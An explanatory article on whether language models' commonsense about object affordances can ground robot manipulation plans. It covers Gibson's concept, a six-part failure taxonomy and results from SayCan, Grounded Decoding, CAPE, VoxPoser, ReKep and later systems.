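# Can language models' commonsense about object affordances ground robot action plans?

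## What an affordance is and what a robot must get right to use one

An affordance is an action that an object, or one of its parts, makes possible for a particular body. The handle of a mug affords holding to a person and to many robot grippers. Robotics researchers borrowed the idea from psychology because identifying an object isn't enough for a robot to work out where to touch it or which way to push. Since about 2022, many of them have tried to get that information from language models. A language model with no robot training can output that people hold a hammer by the handle and pull a drawer to open it. A robot arm also needs the position of the handle in front of it, a path to get there and some way of telling whether the grasp held.

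### Gibson's idea and what robotics kept of it

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, the psychologist James J. Gibson used "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". He wrote that an affordance "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer", and in several of his examples what an object affords depends on the size of the body. A flat, rigid surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which differs between children and adults. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one, because the opposite faces must be closer together than the hand can span, so a large object needs a handle.

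Affordances can also be harmful, and people can misjudge them. A knife affords cutting, but it also affords being cut to someone who grabs it by the blade. Someone who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway walks into it. For Gibson, an affordance does not change when the observer's needs change, so a postbox affords posting a letter even to a passer-by who has no letter. Gibson worked through examples and never gave one precise definition, and ecological psychologists still argue about what affordances are, as the blog commentary *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026) acknowledges.

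Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly, without an internal model. Robotics mostly dropped that idea. According to *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (Yaseen, Thill and Raja, 2026), the field kept a representation that links vision to action by marking where and how to interact with an object. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) places this representation between understanding an instruction and generating a motion. In practice, it usually pairs a part with an action, such as a lid with lifting, a button with pushing or a drawer with pulling.

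A planner can represent affordances without accounting for the robot's body. In *AutoGPT+P*, Birr, Pohl and colleagues (2024) built a planner for humanoid robots that assigns affordances to whole classes of object. They had ChatGPT produce the list, in one version by answering yes-or-no questions about each class. They acknowledge that this departs from Gibson because it leaves out the agent's capabilities. The shortcut is reasonable for a single known robot, but it fails when the robot changes. Human annotators mark the body of a mug as something to wrap a hand around, and Yaseen and colleagues checked that judgement against two grippers, one that opens to 85 millimetres and one that opens to 140. The smaller gripper could not pick up some of the mugs, even though the annotators were right about human hands.

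Confusingly, "affordance" has another meaning in SayCan, a 2022 system that used a language model to help choose robot skills. There it means how feasible an action is for the robot in its current situation. Birr and colleagues point out that this differs from a list of what objects are good for.

### The models and the machinery

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to produce more text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input, so it can answer questions about a photograph of a kitchen counter. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that this approach is attractive because the web offers broad knowledge of the world, while robot datasets have been several orders of magnitude smaller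 and engineers traditionally trained a separate controller for each robot and task.

These types are becoming less distinct. Kadam and Parsa report that Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 models control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) shows across twelve benchmarks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also a general-purpose model, handles manipulation tasks previously done by specialised models.

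Three more terms recur in this field. The end effector is the part at the end of the robot's arm that touches things, such as a gripper, a hand, a suction cup or a plain rod. In zero-shot use, the model gets no training or worked examples for the task. In closed-loop control, the robot checks the result of each action before choosing the next, while in open-loop control it runs its whole plan without checking.

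### From object to checked result

*Empowering Large Language Models on Robotic Manipulation with Affordance Prompting* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a task that looks trivial. A purple block lies on a table with the robot's arm to its left, and the instruction is to push the block to the left side of the table. A language model that plans without grounding, meaning without tying its words to the actual objects, places and motions in front of the robot, may send the arm straight at the block. The arm then hits the block's left side and pushes it to the right.

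Some made-up coordinates show what a working plan involves. Let x grow to the right and y away from the viewer, in centimetres, and treat the tip of the arm as a point at (10, 50). The block is 10 cm wide and its centre is at (50, 50), so its left face lies at x = 45 and its right face at x = 55. The centre should end up at x = 15. The judgement "push the block left" has to pass through six steps before anyone can call the task done:

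1. Choose the object: the purple block, and not a green one beside it.
2. Choose the part: the right side.
3. Locate the part: the face at x = 55, between y = 45 and y = 55.
4. Choose the motion: from (10, 50) to (10, 62), across to (62, 62), down to (62, 50), then left to (20, 50). The detour clears the block's far edge by 7 cm.
5. Execute it: the tip must meet the face near its middle, since a push near a corner would spin the block.
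6. Check the result: a new image should show the block's centre at x = 15.

Commonsense from text helps with some steps in this chain more than others. A model can learn from text alone that "to move something left, push on its right side", because the rule holds on any table. The number 55 applies only to the current scene, so it has to come from a camera or another sensor. Part grounding means picking out the part to act on and finding it in the image. Execution depends on motors, friction and calibration. A language model may have a lot of general information about these, but none about the specific robot and its surroundings.

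Cheng and colleagues have the language model predict what would happen after each possible contact and then give each side of the block an affordance value, a score for how useful that part is to contact for the given goal. Here the goal is to push the block left, so the right side should score high and the left side low. An instruction to push the block right would reverse these scores. Affordances in Gibson's sense don't depend on the goal, so all four sides of the block afford pushing whatever anyone wants.

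### Six ways to fail

A failure somewhere along the chain gets one of six labels.

| Label | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong part | The system acts on a part that does not serve the goal | A cook takes a hot pan by the rim |
| Wrong location | It has the right part but the wrong place for it | A hand in the dark pats the wall beside the light switch |
| Wrong motion | It reaches the right part and moves it the wrong way | A visitor pushes a door that opens with a pull |
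| Unfit for the object's state or the robot's body | The action suits such objects in general, but not this one now, or not this body | A child tries to lift a basketball with one hand |
| Imprecise execution | The plan is right and the movement misses by a little | A key scrapes the metal beside the keyhole |
| False belief of success | The task has failed and the system treats it as done | Someone walks away from a fridge door that has not quite shut |

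A robot that picks the wrong object has also picked a wrong part, so the first label covers that case too.

A model can choose the wrong part or the wrong location, and it can make either error without the other. In *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, Sattigeri (2026) asked VLMs what motion a robot should apply to a camera, with its button as the part to be scored. The models described how to pick the camera up, which is a sensible answer about a different part. A model can also name the button correctly but point to a spot beside it, or point to the button but call it something else. Sattigeri's *GroundBench* (2026) therefore scores the name and the point separately.

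Real attempts are less clear-cut than the table. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that several symptoms often appear in the same trial, which makes the cause hard to identify. The sensible rule is to label the earliest error that led to the rest. If a gripper closes beside a sponge and then carries nothing to the pot, the failure is imprecise execution at the grasp, and the empty trip is a consequence. False belief of success is a second label, added to the first, because a system has to fail at something before it can be wrong about having succeeded. This false belief is common enough to matter. *FailBench* (2026), a test of how well VLMs judge recorded robot attempts, found that they lean towards declaring success when the evidence is ambiguous.

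### Why one success rate is not enough

The usual measure in robotics is the success rate, the share of attempts that meet the task's full success criterion. It is the right number for deciding whether to buy the robot, but it is little help in repairing it. If each of the six steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. A robot with five flawless steps and a sixth that works 53% of the time has the same success rate but needs a very different repair.

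In the 2025 benchmarking study, researchers trained two VLAs, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, to put a sponge into a pot, then moved the objects to random positions. The models succeeded in 11% and 12% of trials. Despite these low success rates, the gripper reached roughly the right place about 80% of the time across the study's tasks. With the sponge, it tended to miss the grasp by less than a centimetre, an error that more commonsense about sponges would not have corrected.

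Closed-loop control also makes success rates harder to interpret, because it lets the robot retry after a failure. If a single attempt works 53% of the time, and the robot notices every failure and does no damage by failing, allowing three attempts raises the success rate to 1 − 0.47³ ≈ 90%. The success rate therefore depends on how many steps the testers allow, and two systems tested with different limits are hard to compare.

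Testing the judgement by itself, before any arm moves, avoids some of these problems, but a model can score well on such a test without using the image. Sattigeri's test set had 19 objects with moving parts. The correct action was "pull" for ten of them, "push" for eight and "lift" for one. A program that always answers "pull" therefore scores 10/19, or 0.526. This is a constant baseline, the score of a fixed answer that ignores the image. A model that scores 0.45 on the same objects does worse than this baseline, even though 0.45 is well above the 0.2 expected from random guessing among five options.

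Location tests need the same check. Sattigeri first counted a predicted grasp point as correct if it fell within 15% of the image diagonal from the true one. The tool was mostly in the middle of the photographs, so a program that always pointed to the centre of the image scored 0.929. Several models had perfect scores under this rule, but those scores showed almost nothing about whether the models could find the grasp point. A model has to beat the constant baseline to show that it used the image. Even that is weak evidence, since a model given the word "drawer" can answer "pull" without using the image.

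### What "reliable" has to mean

To judge whether language models understand affordances well enough for robots, an engineer needs to know which steps of the chain each system performs reliably, on which objects, and how serious its errors would be. A simple yes or no would not be much use.

Affordances are easiest to judge for familiar objects in plain view. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) describes affordance predictions as unreliable in cluttered or novel settings and over long tasks. How accurate a judgement must be depends on the consequences of an error. A robot that pushes a wooden block the wrong way can try again if it notices the mistake, but one that does the same with a full glass near the edge of a table may not get a second attempt. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that even GPT-6 Astra often struggles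 to verify physical success and cannot reliably recover from irreversible failures. A judgement that is right four times in five may be good enough for the block but far too unreliable for the glass.

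## SayCan: the language model proposes and a learned value function checks

In early 2022 a large language model could write a convincing plan for a household chore, but a simulated agent could rarely carry it out. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, using VirtualHome, a simulator in which an agent acts through short commands such as "walk to living room" or "open fridge". They showed GPT-3 one worked example of a different task, then had it plan 88 household tasks. Ten people judged whether the steps would complete each task. On average they approved 77.86% of GPT-3's plans, compared with 70.05% of plans that other people had written with a restrictive graphical tool. VirtualHome could run only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans from start to finish.

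Some of the failures came from wording. The simulator accepts "switch on TV" but not "open TV". Others were physical, such as taking milk from a fridge that nobody had opened. The open door is a precondition, something that must be true before the action can work. The 7.79% reflects both kinds of failure, so it understates what the model knew about fridges. GPT-3 also had no information about the particular house.

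Huang and colleagues then used a second language model to replace each step with the closest of 47,522 allowed commands, and chose worked examples that resembled the task. The share of plans that could be executed rose to 73.05%, but the share that people judged correct fell to 66.13%. Executability alone is weak evidence that a plan is good. GPT-2, a much smaller model, reached 39.40% executability without any of these aids, mostly by repeating the example plan, which was for a different task.

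### Usefulness times the chance of success

A few months later, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented SayCan, which they ran on a wheeled kitchen robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. Their running example is the request "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless if the kitchen has none or the robot cannot operate one. SayCan avoids this by restricting the model to a fixed list of things the robot can do:

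1. Engineers list the robot's skills. Each has a short label, such as "pick up the sponge", and a controller that performs it.
2. The language model receives the instruction and the steps so far, and assigns each label a probability of being the next step.
3. A separate function estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current state.
4. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill and runs the skill with the largest product.
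5. It adds that skill's label to the plan and starts again from step 2, until the winning label is "done".

As a formula, with k standing for a skill:

**next skill = the k that maximises P(k succeeds | current state) × P(label of k | instruction, earlier steps)**

The product estimates the chance that a skill will move the task forward, if we assume that a failed skill achieves nothing and that the model's probability for a label is the probability that the skill is the right one. The second assumption holds only loosely, because a language model's probability also depends on phrasing. Ahn and colleagues found that misspelling a label, or writing "a" instead of "an", could distort the scores.

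Suppose someone has just told the robot about the spill and no sponge is in view. The numbers below are invented, and the language model assigns the rest of its probability to other skills.

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
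| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Guided by the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying the model's probability for each action by the estimated chance of success gives finding a sponge the highest score. Once the robot is in front of the sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85 and the model's probability for that action to 0.80, so picking it up scores 0.68 and becomes the next step. But if the success estimate had been wrong at the start, say 0.70 for a sponge that wasn't there, picking it up would have scored 0.35 and been chosen.

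### Where the success estimates came from

PaLM, the Google language model in the main experiments, received no camera images and was not used to assess whether the robot could grasp something. For picking things up, Ahn and colleagues used a value function, a model that predicts how much reward a robot will collect from its present situation. They trained it by reinforcement learning, largely in simulation, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, so the predicted reward amounts to a probability of success. They had to adjust the raw values by hand, so that 0.2 or less became a probability of 0, 0.35 became 0.5, and 0.5 or more became 1.

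A second model, trained by imitation, produced the grasping motions. Its training data included 68,000 demonstrations that people recorded over 11 months by steering ten real robots, and 12,000 successful attempts that the robots made on their own.

The other skills had much simpler checks. For "go to" and "find", the system used the distance to the objects, whose locations were already known. "Put down" always scored 1.0, because the researchers found that the language model already placed it after a pick-up. "Done" had a fixed score of 0.1. The affordances for picking up therefore came from robot experience, while for putting down SayCan relied on the language model's ordering of steps. Later systems used models to judge affordances directly.

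### 101 instructions in two kitchens

The researchers tested 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that needed ten or more steps. They ran them in a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, and in a real office kitchen. Three people rated each plan and each video of the robot at work, and at least two had to judge a plan or video successful for it to count. In the mock kitchen, 84% of plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

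In the mock kitchen, 84% of SayCan's plans were correct, compared with 67% when the system ignored the success estimates and took the skill the language model scored highest. A version that let the model write freely and then matched each step to the nearest skill reached 74%. Grounding therefore cut wrong plans by about half, from 33% to 16%, but the rise in correct plans is smaller than the near doubling of performance described in the paper's introduction.

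The estimates helped most when the right step depended on the robot's situation. Eleven instructions tested this, some by repeating one request from different starting points. For example, "Put the coke can down on the far counter" needs a different first step if the can is already in the gripper. SayCan planned seven of the eleven correctly, compared with two without the estimates. The language model was just as necessary. Given the full instruction directly, without a planner, the grasping model completed none of the 101 tasks.

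Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance estimates. This split is rough because it is based on about sixteen failed plans in the mock kitchen. Many of the language model's errors came from stopping too soon, such as after bringing the first of two objects. It also handled negation poorly, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple".

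The split leaves out movement failures, which were the larger problem in the real kitchen. When an instruction spelled out the steps, as in "pick up the apple and move it to the trash", 93% of plans there were correct, but the robot completed only 47% of the tasks. In a separate test with drawers, every plan was correct, but only 33% of attempts succeeded. The robot often failed to open the drawer wide enough or close it completely.

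SayCan also had no direct way to detect that a skill had failed. It added the skill's label to the plan whether or not the skill had worked, so after a missed grasp, the language model would continue from a text in which the robot had picked up the sponge. The value function might still give picking up the sponge a high score, but the language model would be unlikely to propose it again.

The paper calls the system zero-shot because it needed no further training for the test instructions, but its prompt contained 17 worked examples of similar requests. In a text-only simulation, the share of complete, correct plans rose from 10% with no examples to 88% with all 17.

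### Checking every word

SayCan has to score its whole list before each step, and the list grows quickly. A robot that can put any of 50 objects on any other has 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible pick-and-place commands. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, avoided the list by applying the check while the language model was still writing the command. (Wenlong Huang was also first author of the VirtualHome study.) A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Grounded Decoding picks each one as follows:

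**next token = the w that maximises P(w | instruction, text so far) × G(text so far + w | current state)**

G is a grounding score, which rates how well the unfinished command fits the scene. "Pick up" should score well as long as the robot can pick up something. The score should fall only when the next word names an object that is missing or out of reach. G can also reflect concerns other than feasibility, such as safety. In one set of simulated packing tasks, knives and red boxes stood for hazards, and a simple rule gave a score near zero to any command containing "knife" or "red".

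On simulated tasks with blocks and bowls that were absent from the prompt, Grounded Decoding raised success from 28% without grounding to 44% when it kept only the best token at each step. Success reached 50% with beam search, which keeps several unfinished commands and so can drop one that starts well but ends badly. In a direct comparison, SayCan was slightly more accurate, at 64% against 60% for Grounded Decoding with beam search and 50% without. Grounded Decoding's advantages were an open vocabulary and less computation, since SayCan processed about 114 times as many tokens as the version without beam search.

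In the real-kitchen test, the grounding score came only from an object detector, which detected whether an object was present but not what the robot could do with it. The language model used the detector to write a short thought naming the objects to fetch, and SayCan's scoring then chose the steps as before. For requests that named the object, this system tied with SayCan, with 85% planned correctly and 57% completed. For vague requests such as "bring me a fruit", correct plans rose from 33% to 58% and completed tasks from 25% to 44%. Knowing which fruit is on the counter clearly helps, but the test provides no evidence about word-by-word affordance checks on a physical robot.

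### Asking again after a failure

A feasibility check can rule out an impossible step without selecting the step that would make it possible. For example, suppose a robot needs milk from a closed fridge, and the language model gives "grab milk" 0.60, "walk to table" 0.10 and "open fridge" 0.05 (these numbers are again invented). The check multiplies the first by 0 and the others by 1, so the robot walks to the table. "Open fridge" was feasible and necessary, but the language model gave it a low score, as if the fridge were already open.

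*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tries to correct failed steps by telling the language model about the failure. When the model proposes a step, the system matches it to one of the robot's skills and tests that skill's hand-written preconditions against the current state. If a precondition fails, the system prompts the model again for a corrective action. The new prompt can report only that the step failed, add which action and object were involved, or state the cause, for example that the agent has no free hand. The fullest version also includes three worked examples of errors and corrections.

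The comparison covered 100 household tasks in seven VirtualHome scenes. Five people judged each plan in a sample of half the tasks. SayCan was given a perfect feasibility check, so it never attempted an impossible step.

| Method | Plans judged correct | Fully executable |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 VirtualHome method, no feedback | 38.15% | 72.52% |
| SayCan with a perfect feasibility check | 28.89% | 100.00% |
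| CAPE, stating the cause of each failure | 42.59% | 98.29% |
| The same, with a new scoring rule | 48.52% | 98.57% |
| The same, with three worked corrections | 49.63% | 96.29% |

SayCan's plans always ran, yet people judged them correct less often than plans from the method with no feedback. Raman and colleagues explain that, much as in the milk example, the check narrows the options until the most likely feasible action no longer leads towards the goal.

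Error messages account for only part of the rise from 28.89% to 49.63%. CAPE got 41.11% when the prompt reported only that a step had failed, and stating the cause added about 1.5 points. The new rule for matching the model's wording to allowed actions added about six. SayCan may also have been at a disadvantage because the CAPE team used its own version, which scored at most 1,500 of more than 50,000 possible actions at each step. Scoring them all would have taken too long.

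The team also tested CAPE on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with one arm, using six tasks, such as getting things ready for a run, in each of two scenes. People judged 50.00% of CAPE's plans correct and 28.33% of SayCan's, though twelve combinations of task and scene make a small sample. Re-prompting led the robot to stand up before walking and to deal with having only one gripper. The researchers assumed that each skill would work perfectly once its preconditions held, so these figures don't account for missed grasps.

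Most precondition errors belong under "unfit for the object's state or the robot's body", and many are mundane. Raman and colleagues sorted 192 errors from the method with no feedback and found that 51% came from trying to use an object the agent wasn't holding.

### Newer planners still need help with preconditions

GPT-3 and PaLM are several generations old, so the 2022 and 2023 scores do not measure what a current model can plan. Dividing the work between a language model and another component is still in use. *TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models a full text description of a simulated home and an indirect request, such as a remark that rain was blowing into the office. When GPT-5 wrote the actions directly, it completed 45.5% of the VirtualHome tasks that had only a goal to reach. It completed 73.5% when the system first narrowed the description to relevant objects,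 had GPT-5 list the goals, and left the actions to a fixed program that handled preconditions such as opening a container. The older GPT-4o rose from 8.0% to 49.0%. The system changed several things at once, so these gains do not isolate the effect of handling preconditions.

*CausGround* (2026) comes closer to isolating it, using 75 VirtualHome tasks that models had to plan from images. Its system compares successful and failed attempts and keeps the conditions that distinguish them. In one case, a model picked the right chair but kept trying to sit down without first going near it. With the learned preconditions and effects, average success across three open Qwen3.5 models rose from 24.9% to 53.3%. For the 27-billion-parameter model, success rose from 33.3% to 36.0% with a more orderly description of the scene, to 53.3% with the learned preconditions and effects, and to 62.7% with both.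 Stronger models existed in 2026 and may need less help.

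## VoxPoser and ReKep: turning affordances into maps and constraints for a motion planner

SayCan could choose only among skills that engineers had already built. If none of those skills opened drawers, it could not use the language model's knowledge of drawers. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove that limit in *VoxPoser*. In their system, the language model specifies where a movement should go and what it should avoid, and a motion planner, a program that searches for a path through space, works out the movement.

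Code links the language model to the controller. The controller needs a rapid stream of precise commands, which a language model cannot practically write as text. But the model can write a short Python program that calls a detector to locate an object's handle and does arithmetic on the result.

### One instruction, from words to a path

The running example in the paper is "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase". GPT-4 infers that the gripper should hold the handle, that the handle has to move outwards and that the arm should keep away from the vase. The system then works as follows:

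1. GPT-4 splits the instruction into subtasks: grasp the handle, then pull the drawer open.
2. For the first subtask, it writes code that asks an object detector for the handle and the vase. The detector draws a box around each, a second model traces the outline, and depth cameras turn the outline into points in space.
3. The code fills in value maps, which are 3D grids laid over the robot's workspace. Each has 100 cells along every side, a million in all. Cells at the handle get high values in an attraction map, and cells around the vase get high values in an avoidance map.
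4. The system smooths both maps, so that the values change gradually with distance.
5. The planner searches for a path towards high attraction and low avoidance. Other maps set the gripper's angle, its speed and whether it is open.
6. The arm moves to the first point on the path. The planner then makes a new path from the latest camera images, five times a second.

The planner gives attraction twice the weight of avoidance, so a cell's score is effectively 2 × attraction − avoidance. Suppose the gripper's next move can be either to a cell near the vase, on the straight line to the handle, or to a cell off to one side. Using invented values, the direct cell has an attraction of 0.80 and an avoidance of 0.70, so it scores 0.90. The side cell, with 0.75 and 0.05, scores 1.45, so the arm goes around the vase. Without the warning about the vase, the direct cell would have scored higher, with 1.60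 to the side cell's 1.50.

The code GPT-4 writes stays the same throughout a subtask and only the coordinates change, so the planner can replan without running GPT-4 again. If someone moves the vase, the avoidance values move with it.

### What VoxPoser could do

Huang and colleagues tested VoxPoser on a tabletop arm with five tasks: moving to one object while avoiding another, laying out utensils for pasta, closing a drawer, opening a vitamin bottle and sweeping paper into a dustpan. It succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts (88%). A comparison system, in which a language model filled in the details of simple commands such as "move to this position", succeeded in 24%. When the researchers pushed the arm, moved the objects or undid the robot's progress, VoxPoser's success rate fell to 70% and the comparison system's fell to zero. The comparison system had no ready-made pick-and-place skill, which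 probably lowered its success rate.

The drawer task in that count was closing a drawer, which is more forgiving than opening one. In simulated tests of opening things, VoxPoser succeeded in 6.7% of attempts with a door, 3.3% with a window and 18.3% with a fridge. Its proposed paths usually made sense but were not good enough to complete the tasks. The simulated robot then practised by trying small random variations on each path and learning how the object responded. After less than three minutes of practice, success rose to 88.3%, 80.0% and 91.7%. Robots that practised without a proposed path reached only 58.3%, 36.7% and 70.0%, and they ran past the 12-hour limit. Knowledge such as the fact that a door handle has to go down before the door will open therefore rarely produced a working plan by itself, but it made practice much faster and more successful.

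A larger simulated test used 13 tasks with blocks, lines and a cabinet, and 2,766 different instructions. On kinds of instruction and object absent from the prompt, VoxPoser succeeded in 65.0% of object-handling tasks and 76.7% of tasks with spatial conditions, such as slowing down near a block. The system with simple commands succeeded in 17.5% and 25.0%. A neural network trained to produce similar maps failed every time.

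The VoxPoser paper also sorts errors by module, using the simulator's exact positions and physics for comparison. A specification error means that the language model wrote the wrong map. A misjudged affordance would appear as this kind of error, usually as a wrong part or a wrong motion, and VoxPoser made fewer of them than either of the other systems. Perception errors put the right values in the wrong location. Dynamics errors come from mispredicting how an object will move when the robot touches it. On the physical robot, most errors came from perception. The detector was sensitive to how the objects lay at the start, and it was less reliable on parts than on whole objects, which is a problem for a method that needs to locate the handle and not just the drawer.

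### ReKep: relations between numbered points

A map of good and bad places helps less when the angle of an object matters. To pour tea, a robot has to keep the pot upright while moving it, bring the spout over the cup and only then tilt it. *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with *VoxPoser*, replaces the maps with constraints on marked points on the objects, called keypoints.

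A vision model divides each object in the camera image into regions with similar features and proposes a keypoint in each. The system thins out points that lie within 8 cm of each other, which leaves few on an object as small as a mug. It numbers the remaining points on the image and gives the image to GPT-4o with the instruction. GPT-4o divides the task into stages and writes two kinds of constraint as Python functions. Sub-goal constraints must hold at the end of a stage, and path constraints must hold throughout it.

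Each function takes the keypoint positions and returns a number, and the constraint holds when that number is zero or less. One requirement for pouring is that the spout should be 10 cm above the cup's opening. If k₁ is the spout and k₂ the centre of the opening, both in metres, it can be written as:

**f(k) = ‖k₁ − (k₂ + (0, 0, 0.10))‖ ≤ 0**

The bars stand for distance. If the opening is at (0.50, 0.20, 0.12), the spout should be at (0.50, 0.20, 0.22). A spout at (0.50, 0.24, 0.25) is 4 cm too far to one side and 3 cm too high, so f = √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05, or 5 cm. GPT-4o has to supply only the relation and the 10 cm. If the cup slides across the table, the same function gives a new target. Two keypoints on the pot also define a direction, so another function can require a tilt without GPT-4o having to work out a rotation.

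An optimizer then searches for the gripper pose (position and angle) with the lowest total penalty. Each broken constraint adds a heavy penalty, while near-collisions and poses that the arm cannot reach add smaller ones. The optimizer calculates where the spout will end up by assuming that the pot moves rigidly with the gripper. The first search takes about a second, and later ones run about ten times a second as cameras follow the keypoints. If someone pulls the teapot out of the gripper, a path constraint fails and the system returns to the grasping stage.

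This is closed-loop control, but it checks geometry rather than whether the robot achieved the result a person wants. The system moves to the next stage when the gripper is close enough to its target pose. Even the researchers' criterion for successful pouring was that the pot stayed upright while being moved and the spout then tilted above the cup. It did not include whether any tea went in.

The prompt also gave GPT-4o written examples of constraints for pouring from a teapot and for folding sleeves, so those tasks were not strictly zero-shot. It included no examples for stowing a book or packing shoes.

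### Asking for relations instead of numbers

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CoPa*, a separate team, wrote constraints on whole parts instead of points. They represented a slender part, such as a hammer's handle, as an arrow, and other parts as flat surfaces. The VLM, GPT-4V, then chose relations such as "Vector 2 points downward", and a solver found a pose that satisfied them. (The grasping half of CoPa, which outlines the part to hold, belongs with task-oriented grasping.)

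The CoPa experiments directly tested whether constraints help. The system succeeded in 63% of attempts at ten tasks on a physical arm, but in only 37% when GPT-4V had to output the gripper's poses as numbers instead of constraints. The whole difference came from six tasks, such as pressing a button with a stick or putting a flower in a vase, where average success fell from 58% to 15%. The two versions scored the same on the other four, which included finding scissors and sweeping nuts. GPT-4V could often choose the right relation between two parts when it could not calculate the pose that would produce it.

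### Where ReKep failed

The ReKep team used two set-ups, a single arm on a wheeled base without motors and a fixed pair of arms. They compared three systems: VoxPoser adapted to use GPT-4o, ReKep with automatic constraints, and ReKep with constraints that people had annotated. The main results in *ReKep* (2024) give the successes out of ten for each task:

| Task | VoxPoser | ReKep, automatic | ReKep, human-annotated |
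|---|---|---|---|
| Pour tea | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Put a can in the recycling bin | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Stow a book on a shelf | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Tape a box | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Fold a sweater | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Pack shoes | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Fold a blanket with a person | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| All seven tasks | 10.0% | 44.3% | 68.6% |

VoxPoser, which had scored 88% a year earlier, scored 10% here, mainly because these tasks required much more control over angles and three of them needed two arms working together. When the researchers moved objects during three of the tasks, automatic ReKep succeeded in 26.7% of attempts, human-annotated ReKep in 46.7% and VoxPoser in 6.7%.

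The last two columns give a rough estimate of how many failures came from the automatic constraints. ReKep failed in 39 of 70 attempts with automatic constraints and 22 of 70 with human-annotated ones, so better constraints might have prevented about 17 of the 39 failures. The other 22 or so would have needed better tracking, planning or control. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but the results suggest that the robot would have failed almost a third of the time even with perfect judgement.

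Huang and colleagues also inspected the failures by hand and traced them to modules. The point tracker caused the largest share, because the arm or another object often hid a keypoint. The tracker can therefore give a wrong location even when GPT-4o has made no mistake. The module that proposes keypoints and GPT-4o itself also caused considerable shares. The optimizer caused fewer errors, since most problems had many acceptable solutions, and object outlining, 3D reconstruction and the arm's controller caused fewer still.

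It is hard to tell whether some of these errors come from bad commonsense. If no keypoint lands on the handle, GPT-4o cannot choose the handle, whatever it knows about teapots. GPT-4o usually erred by referring to the wrong keypoint. If it picked a point on the lid as the place to hold the pot, it misjudged an affordance, and the label is "wrong part". If it meant the handle but misread the number printed beside it, the label is "wrong location". The breakdown by module counts both as VLM errors.

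Geometric calculations can also fail on their own. *WorldSketch* (2026) ran ReKep's released code in simulated kitchens and found that its distance calculation treated some free space next to the kitchen fixtures as solid, including the gripper's starting position.

A clothes-folding test separates planning from movement more cleanly. For eight kinds of garment, the researchers first judged whether the keypoints and constraints gave a workable way to fold it, and 52.5% did. They then ran only the workable plans on the robot, which completed 73.8% of them. At these rates, about 40% of attempts would succeed from start to finish. Planning failed more often than execution, with the share of workable plans ranging from three in ten for dresses to seven in ten for trousers and shorts, although some of the bad plans may have come from missing keypoints. The researchers had switched off point tracking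 because it was unstable on cloth, which removed the main source of errors in the other tasks.

In a simulated version of the tea task, a network trained on 100 demonstrations outperformed ReKep when the objects were in familiar positions, 93% to 75%. The network's success rate fell to 31% in new positions and 14% with new objects, while ReKep's was 68% and 72%. Commonsense helped most in situations the training data didn't cover. But ReKep succeeded only three times in ten on the physical robot, so its simulated scores are a poor guide to its success rate on a real robot.

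The ReKep team left out drawers, doors and other objects with moving parts because they found that these needed better spatial reasoning than VLMs had at the time. For a ten-stage task, preparing a breakfast tray, they had to supply the keypoints and constraints by hand.

### Rewriting the code after a failure

VoxPoser and ReKep used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, but one weakness was in the design of the systems themselves. Both replan the path many times but do not revise the code that guides it. If that code sends the gripper to the wrong part, replanning sends it there again. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) identifies this lack of code revision as the main difference between ReKep and its own method, in which a model rewrites the control code after failed attempts.

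Letting a VLM revise its code during an attempt can make a large difference. In *VLCP*, Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a VLM write a short control function for each of 57 simulated tasks, with no demonstrations. The system succeeded in 3.5% of attempts when it queried the model once per attempt, and in 35.1% when the model could look again and rewrite its code along the way. That success rate is still low, and the system recovered from only 27.3% of failed grasps.

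Newer systems also use code to check results before asking the model for another decision. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), which uses GPT-6 Astra, explains that one program can combine several movements, check each result and retry, whereas a model that calls tools one at a time generally has to run again whenever a step depends on the last result. *CaP-X* (2026) tested how well 12 models write robot code and found that success fell as convenient, human-written high-level functions were taken away. Its own system came close to human reliability on several tasks in simulation and on physical robots, without extra training.

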